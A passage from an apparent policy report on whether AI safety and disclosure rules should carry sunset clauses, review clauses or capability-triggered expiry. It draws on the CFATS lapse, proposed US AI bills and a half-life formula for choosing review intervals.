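Annexes also have a weakness, because a technical detail can decide the outcome. In US lease accounting, the 90% cut-off mattered more in practice than the principle it was meant to implement. Raising the score that triggers stronger safeguards from 0.80 to 0.90 in an annex would loosen the standard as much as a change to the main text. Annex changes therefore also need version numbers, reasons and marked-up comparisons, and changes to thresholds should go through the slower process used for principles. Keeping details in annexes works best for test sets, scoring methods and report formats.

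The amount of extra testing needed to keep results comparable depends on how often the annex changes. Anthropic has recently been releasing nearly five leading models a year. If the annex changed every quarter and developers ran both old and new tests on one release after each change, about four of every five releases would need double testing. If it changed twice a year, about two in five would. The burden would be smaller than these figures suggest, because developers would run both versions only of the tests that had been replaced. A half-yearly schedule, with an emergency procedure for tests that fail in between, would give companies time to plan and researchers an unbroken series of results.

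## Sunset clauses and expiry dates for AI safety rules

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. A review clause requires someone to re-examine the rule by a set date, but the rule stays in force if nobody does. The difference matters only when nobody acts. Under SB 53 and the EU code, a company that skips its yearly review keeps its old safety framework, whereas under a sunset clause the framework would expire.

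Writers don't always distinguish expiry from periodic review. McKinley, in *Sunrises Without Sunsets*, uses "sunset law" for any law that requires periodic review of a program's reasons for existing. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, uses the stricter sense needed here, a clause that ends legal authority on a specified future date. Gersen notes that statutes with such clauses are a significant part of the US Congress's work.

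The argument for putting expiry dates on AI safety rules has four premises:

1. Outdated rules do harm.
2. Rule-makers seldom revise their rules without a deadline.
3. The threat of expiry brings a real review.
4. An accidental lapse does less harm than keeping an outdated rule.

If any of these is false, a review clause would do the job as well or better.

### How much harm outdated rules do

*The Innovation State* (2015), by the legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás, argues that law lags behind disruptive technology and can easily become obsolete, and recommends sunset clauses for such cases. Expiry dates may leave companies unsure which rules will apply to them, but *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (Ranchordás, 2015) argues that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary if laws are to keep up with society, and that this gives people more certainty in the long run.

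Ranchordás supports experimenting with rules when the doubt is about which rules are best, but not when it is about risks to public health or safety. AI safety rules mostly concern the second kind of doubt. For a new technology that may be dangerous, Ranchordás suggests "sunrise clauses", which define constraints such as safety measures in advance. Capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks are similar, since companies write them before any model has reached them.

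Outdated tests can do harm, since a regulator may mistake a score on a saturated test such as ExploitBench for a limit on what a model can do. Most other disclosure items last much longer. An expiry date on the whole 2019 model card would have put at least 24 sound items at risk to remove the few that proved obsolete in the back-test.

### Whether rule-makers revise without a deadline

Several standards discussed earlier support this premise. The accounting board's "interim" insurance standard had no end date and lasted 18 years, and the CONSORT group took 15 years to replace its 2010 checklist.

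Government agencies can be just as slow. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) last completed a documented assessment of risks to the chemical industry in 2015, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. A presidential memorandum in 2024 ordered a new one, and CISA had a draft by February 2025. The next administration then began reviewing the memorandum, and in May 2026 CISA still had no date for issuing the assessment.

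AI companies need deadlines for revising their safety rules less than legislatures and agencies do. Anthropic, for example, revises its safety framework so often that it hardly needs one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, European and voluntary approaches by the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that developers' regular reviews of their own frameworks are no substitute for updating the governing rules when the technology changes significantly, as with autonomous agents.

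### Whether the threat of expiry brings a real review

Colorado passed the first general state sunset law in 1976. It set dates on which state regulatory agencies would close unless the legislature renewed them, and most other states soon passed similar laws. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarizes a 2025 study of these laws by Jones and Quandt. Sunsets on whole agencies were associated with the most consistent economic gains, although the size and durability of the gains varied widely between states. Sunsets on individual rules helped only when legislators examined the rules seriously and a rule really did lapse unless they acted. Otherwise the dates became "symbolic deadlines". Because the study measured economic gains, it provides little evidence on whether sunsets keep safety rules up to date.

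Legislators may also use the threat of expiry for other purposes. Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes sunset review as a bargaining tool that gives a legislature influence over agencies that would otherwise answer mainly to the governor. A review can therefore be thorough without anyone asking whether the rules are out of date.

Kysar (2011) argues that sunset provisions tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and that legislatures should prefer permanent laws. Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, find this argument compelling for tax law but think Kysar applies it too broadly. In their view, the choice between temporary and lasting legislation depends on many factors. The dispute is hard to settle because, as Bar-Siman-Tov points out, there are few empirical studies of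 how legislatures use temporary laws.

Congress can also postpone an expiry date. The Cybersecurity Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about cyber threats, and those protections were originally due to expire in 2025. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted in June 2026 that they would expire at the end of the fiscal year, less than four months later, unless Congress acted. Congress had evidently passed a short extension. A proposal pending at the time would have extended the protections to 2035. Short extensions leave little time for a proper review, and a ten-year renewal delays the next review by a decade.

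### A security program that lapsed by accident

The best-documented test of the fourth premise is the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) program, which the US government set up in 2007 to stop terrorists from stealing or releasing dangerous chemicals. By 2023 it covered about 3,200 high-risk sites, which had to meet 18 security standards. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was supposed to inspect each site every two years.

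Congress had renewed CFATS four times, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Congress Must Act*. In 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to renew it again. Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage of the two-year extension just before the Senate left town. The program's legal authority ended on July 28.

Hardly anyone in Congress had judged CFATS obsolete when it lapsed, and even the companies it regulated wanted it back. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported that the program's roughly 100 inspectors moved to a separate voluntary program in the first days after the lapse. 3E, a chemical-compliance company, described an amendment to the annual defense bill as an attempt to reinstate CFATS, but the program had still not been reinstated when GAO published its report more than three years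 after the lapse.

The companies told GAO that they most missed the screening of staff and visitors for terrorist ties. When the program ended, CISA was continuously checking about 500,000 people against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies can't search themselves. The checks cost about $500,000 a year and had identified 13 people on the list. Even one insider at a high-risk site could do enormous damage, though being on the list doesn't prove that someone is planning an attack. GAO recommended a voluntary replacement. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, disagreed, partly because it no longer had the legal framework for such checks.

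Nobody has measured how much harm the lapse caused. CISA had not assessed it by June 2026, and GAO could not use the old inspection data because CISA no longer kept it in a reliable form. Workforce cuts at CISA also contributed to the later decline in chemical security work, reducing the agency's active staff in this field from 214 to 52 in fiscal year 2025.

If a disclosure law lapsed, the same difficulty would arise, because developers could stop publishing the evidence needed to judge whether the lapse had done harm. The immediate loss might be smaller than with CFATS, since AI companies published system cards before any law required them and would probably continue. But companies sometimes withdraw voluntary disclosures, as AI21 Labs did with its energy figures. Readers can discount a score when they know the test is saturated, but only if the results are still published. The fourth premise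 is therefore much more plausible for a particular test than for the duty to publish results.

The damage from an accidental lapse also depends on who can renew the rule. Under Australia's Legislation Act 2003, most regulations and similar instruments expire about ten years after registration. Ministers and agencies can remake them before then without a new act of parliament, so a single legislator can't end a rule by holding up a renewal bill, the way one did with CFATS.

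### Expiry dates in proposed US AI laws

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo outside audits twice a year. It would also override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. According to DLA Piper, the disclosure duties, the audits and the override of state law would all end after three years. Congress had considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that even the shorter override had brought Trahan significant criticism.

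Representative Erin Houchin argues in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that the bill "ensures Congress remains engaged as this technology continues to evolve". The history of the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) gives reason to doubt this. However, the draft has a fallback that CFATS lacked. If Congress did nothing for three years, both the federal duties and the override of state laws would end, and California and New York could enforce their own disclosure laws again. Outside audits would be mandatory only where a state such as Illinois required them.

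The sponsors took a different approach in the bill they introduced in July, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no expiry date for the Act or for its narrower override of state laws. Instead, the bill attaches time limits and similar conditions to particular decisions:

- The government could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. Renewing a final order would require a fresh finding of risk.
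- A large developer could not develop or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, which it would have to renew every year.
- The Commerce Department would have to revoke an outside auditor's license if new technology made the auditor's methods obsolete.

The license rule is unusual because obsolescence itself triggers legal consequences. Auditors applying for a license would also have to explain how they would keep their benchmarks and methods up to date.

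Other parts of the bill adapt less easily. At least every two years, an official would review the computing and spending thresholds that decide which developers the law covers, but could only raise them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover those developers. Any change to a threshold would also take at least 180 days to take effect. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on July 23.

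### Calculating a review interval

How often to review a rule depends on how quickly its items become obsolete. Suppose they have a constant hazard and a half-life of h, estimated from failure dates. After time T, the share of items still working is 2^(−T/h), so the obsolete share is 1 − 2^(−T/h). Setting that equal to q, the largest obsolete share that readers can tolerate, and solving for T gives the longest acceptable interval:

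T = h × log₂(1 / (1 − q))

If items have a half-life of 12 months and at most 20% may be obsolete at any time, the longest allowable time between reviews, T, is 12 × log₂(1.25), or about 3.9 months. If every review replaces all the obsolete items, their share rises from zero to 20% between reviews and averages about 10%.

| Half-life | Interval if readers tolerate 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
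| 3 months | 2 weeks | 1 month | 3 months |
| 12 months | 1.8 months | 3.9 months | 12 months |
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 11.6 months | 3 years |
| 30 years | 4.6 years | 9.7 years | 30 years |

The interval is proportional to the half-life, so any percentage error in h produces the same percentage error in T. Suppose reviewers assume a half-life of 12 months and meet every 3.9 months, but the true figure is six months. By each review, 36% of the items will be obsolete instead of the expected 20%. If the true figure is 24 months, only 11% will be obsolete, and the reviewers will meet twice as often as they need to.

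Errors of this size are likely. The half-life of Anthropic's framework versions could be anywhere from 52 to 236 days, which gives an interval of 17 to 76 days at a tolerance of 20%. That half-life also measures how quickly versions are revised rather than how quickly they become obsolete.

The formula can also mislead when the hazard isn't constant. The US clinical guidelines described earlier aged slowly at first, so at a tolerance of 10%, reviewers following the formula would have met about four times as often as necessary. AI benchmarks probably have the opposite problem. Some saturate almost as soon as they appear, so a new test may need its first check much earlier than the formula suggests.

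Drafting time shortens the interval further, because items start becoming obsolete before the rule takes effect. If drafting and consultation take three months, a rule with a half-life of 12 months can stay in force for about 0.9 months before 20% of it is obsolete. Shortening the process to 30 days would extend that to about 2.9 months.

The formula can also give the shortest half-life that an existing interval suits. At a tolerance of 20%, a yearly review suits items with a half-life of at least 3.1 years, and the three-year expiry in the Great American AI Act suits items with a half-life of at least 9.3 years. For Australia's ten-year limit, the minimum is 31 years, which is within the rough range of 28 to 48 years estimated for items in the 2019 model card. Cybersecurity benchmarks, however, can become uninformative within months, so no single expiry date suits a framework that contains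 both kinds of item.

### Four designs under bad conditions

An expiry date has to work even when a developer would benefit from delay or a regulator lacks the staff to review anything. Such a staff shortage is realistic, since CISA had active staff in only 25% of its authorized chemical security positions at the end of fiscal year 2025.

| Design | If nobody acts | Developer that gains from delay | Regulator without staff |
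|---|---|---|---|
| The whole framework expires | All its duties end | Needs only to stall the renewal | Can't prepare a renewal in time |
| Only named tests expire | The duty to test remains | May switch to an easier test | Can't name new tests, but the duty survives |
| A stricter rule takes over | Developers face heavier duties | Has a reason to support renewal | May leave compliant developers under the stricter rule |
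| A capability result triggers expiry | The test stays until a model reaches the set score | May withhold its scores | Can rely on published scores |

Setting an expiry date for the whole framework is the riskiest design. CFATS ended even though the regulated companies lobbied to keep it, and powerful companies might lobby against renewing an AI disclosure law. An expiry date in a company's own policy would let the company drop a promise without editing the text. Anthropic and OpenAI had to edit the text when they loosened their promises, so critics could compare the versions.

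If only the named tests expire, a missed deadline does much less damage. Developers would still have to assess whether a model could carry out a serious cyberattack, but after the expiry date they could no longer rely on an old benchmark to show that it couldn't. They could keep publishing the old score for researchers who track trends over time. To stop developers from choosing an easy replacement, the permanent part of the rule could include the conditions suggested earlier for an adequate test.

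A stricter fallback leaves the developer worse off if renewal is delayed. For example, if nobody renewed the list of approved tests, an outside evaluator could choose the tests for each new model. The yearly disclosure statement in the FRONTIER Act works a little like this, since a developer without a current statement would be operating illegally. But the statement covers only ownership, addresses and contact details. The penalty is $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, a small sum for companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years.

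A stricter fallback can also penalize a developer that has done everything required, if renewal needs an official's approval and the office has no staff. Officials would then be under pressure to approve renewals without reading them. It would be safer to let the developer avoid the fallback through its own actions, such as filing a new analysis that meets published conditions.

The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act have the opposite default. If officials did nothing for 90 days, the restriction on the model would end, even if the danger remained. This protects companies from outdated restrictions, but it gives a developer a reason to wait out the order and requires an understaffed department to keep producing new findings.

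A capability trigger follows the technology more closely than any expiry date. A rule that ended reliance on ExploitBench once any model scored 90% would have taken effect when OpenAI reported a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra. Outside testers' results should also count, so that a developer can't keep an easy test in use by withholding its own results. A trigger can still fail if faulty tasks hold scores down. A 90% trigger would have kept SWE-bench Verified in use, because the best score was 80.9% when OpenAI dropped it.

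A named test therefore needs both a capability trigger and an expiry date, and its use should end at whichever comes first. If nobody has approved a replacement by then, an outside evaluator should choose one. The duty to test and publish results should have a review clause instead, because readers would lose far more if it lapsed by accident than if it were revised late.
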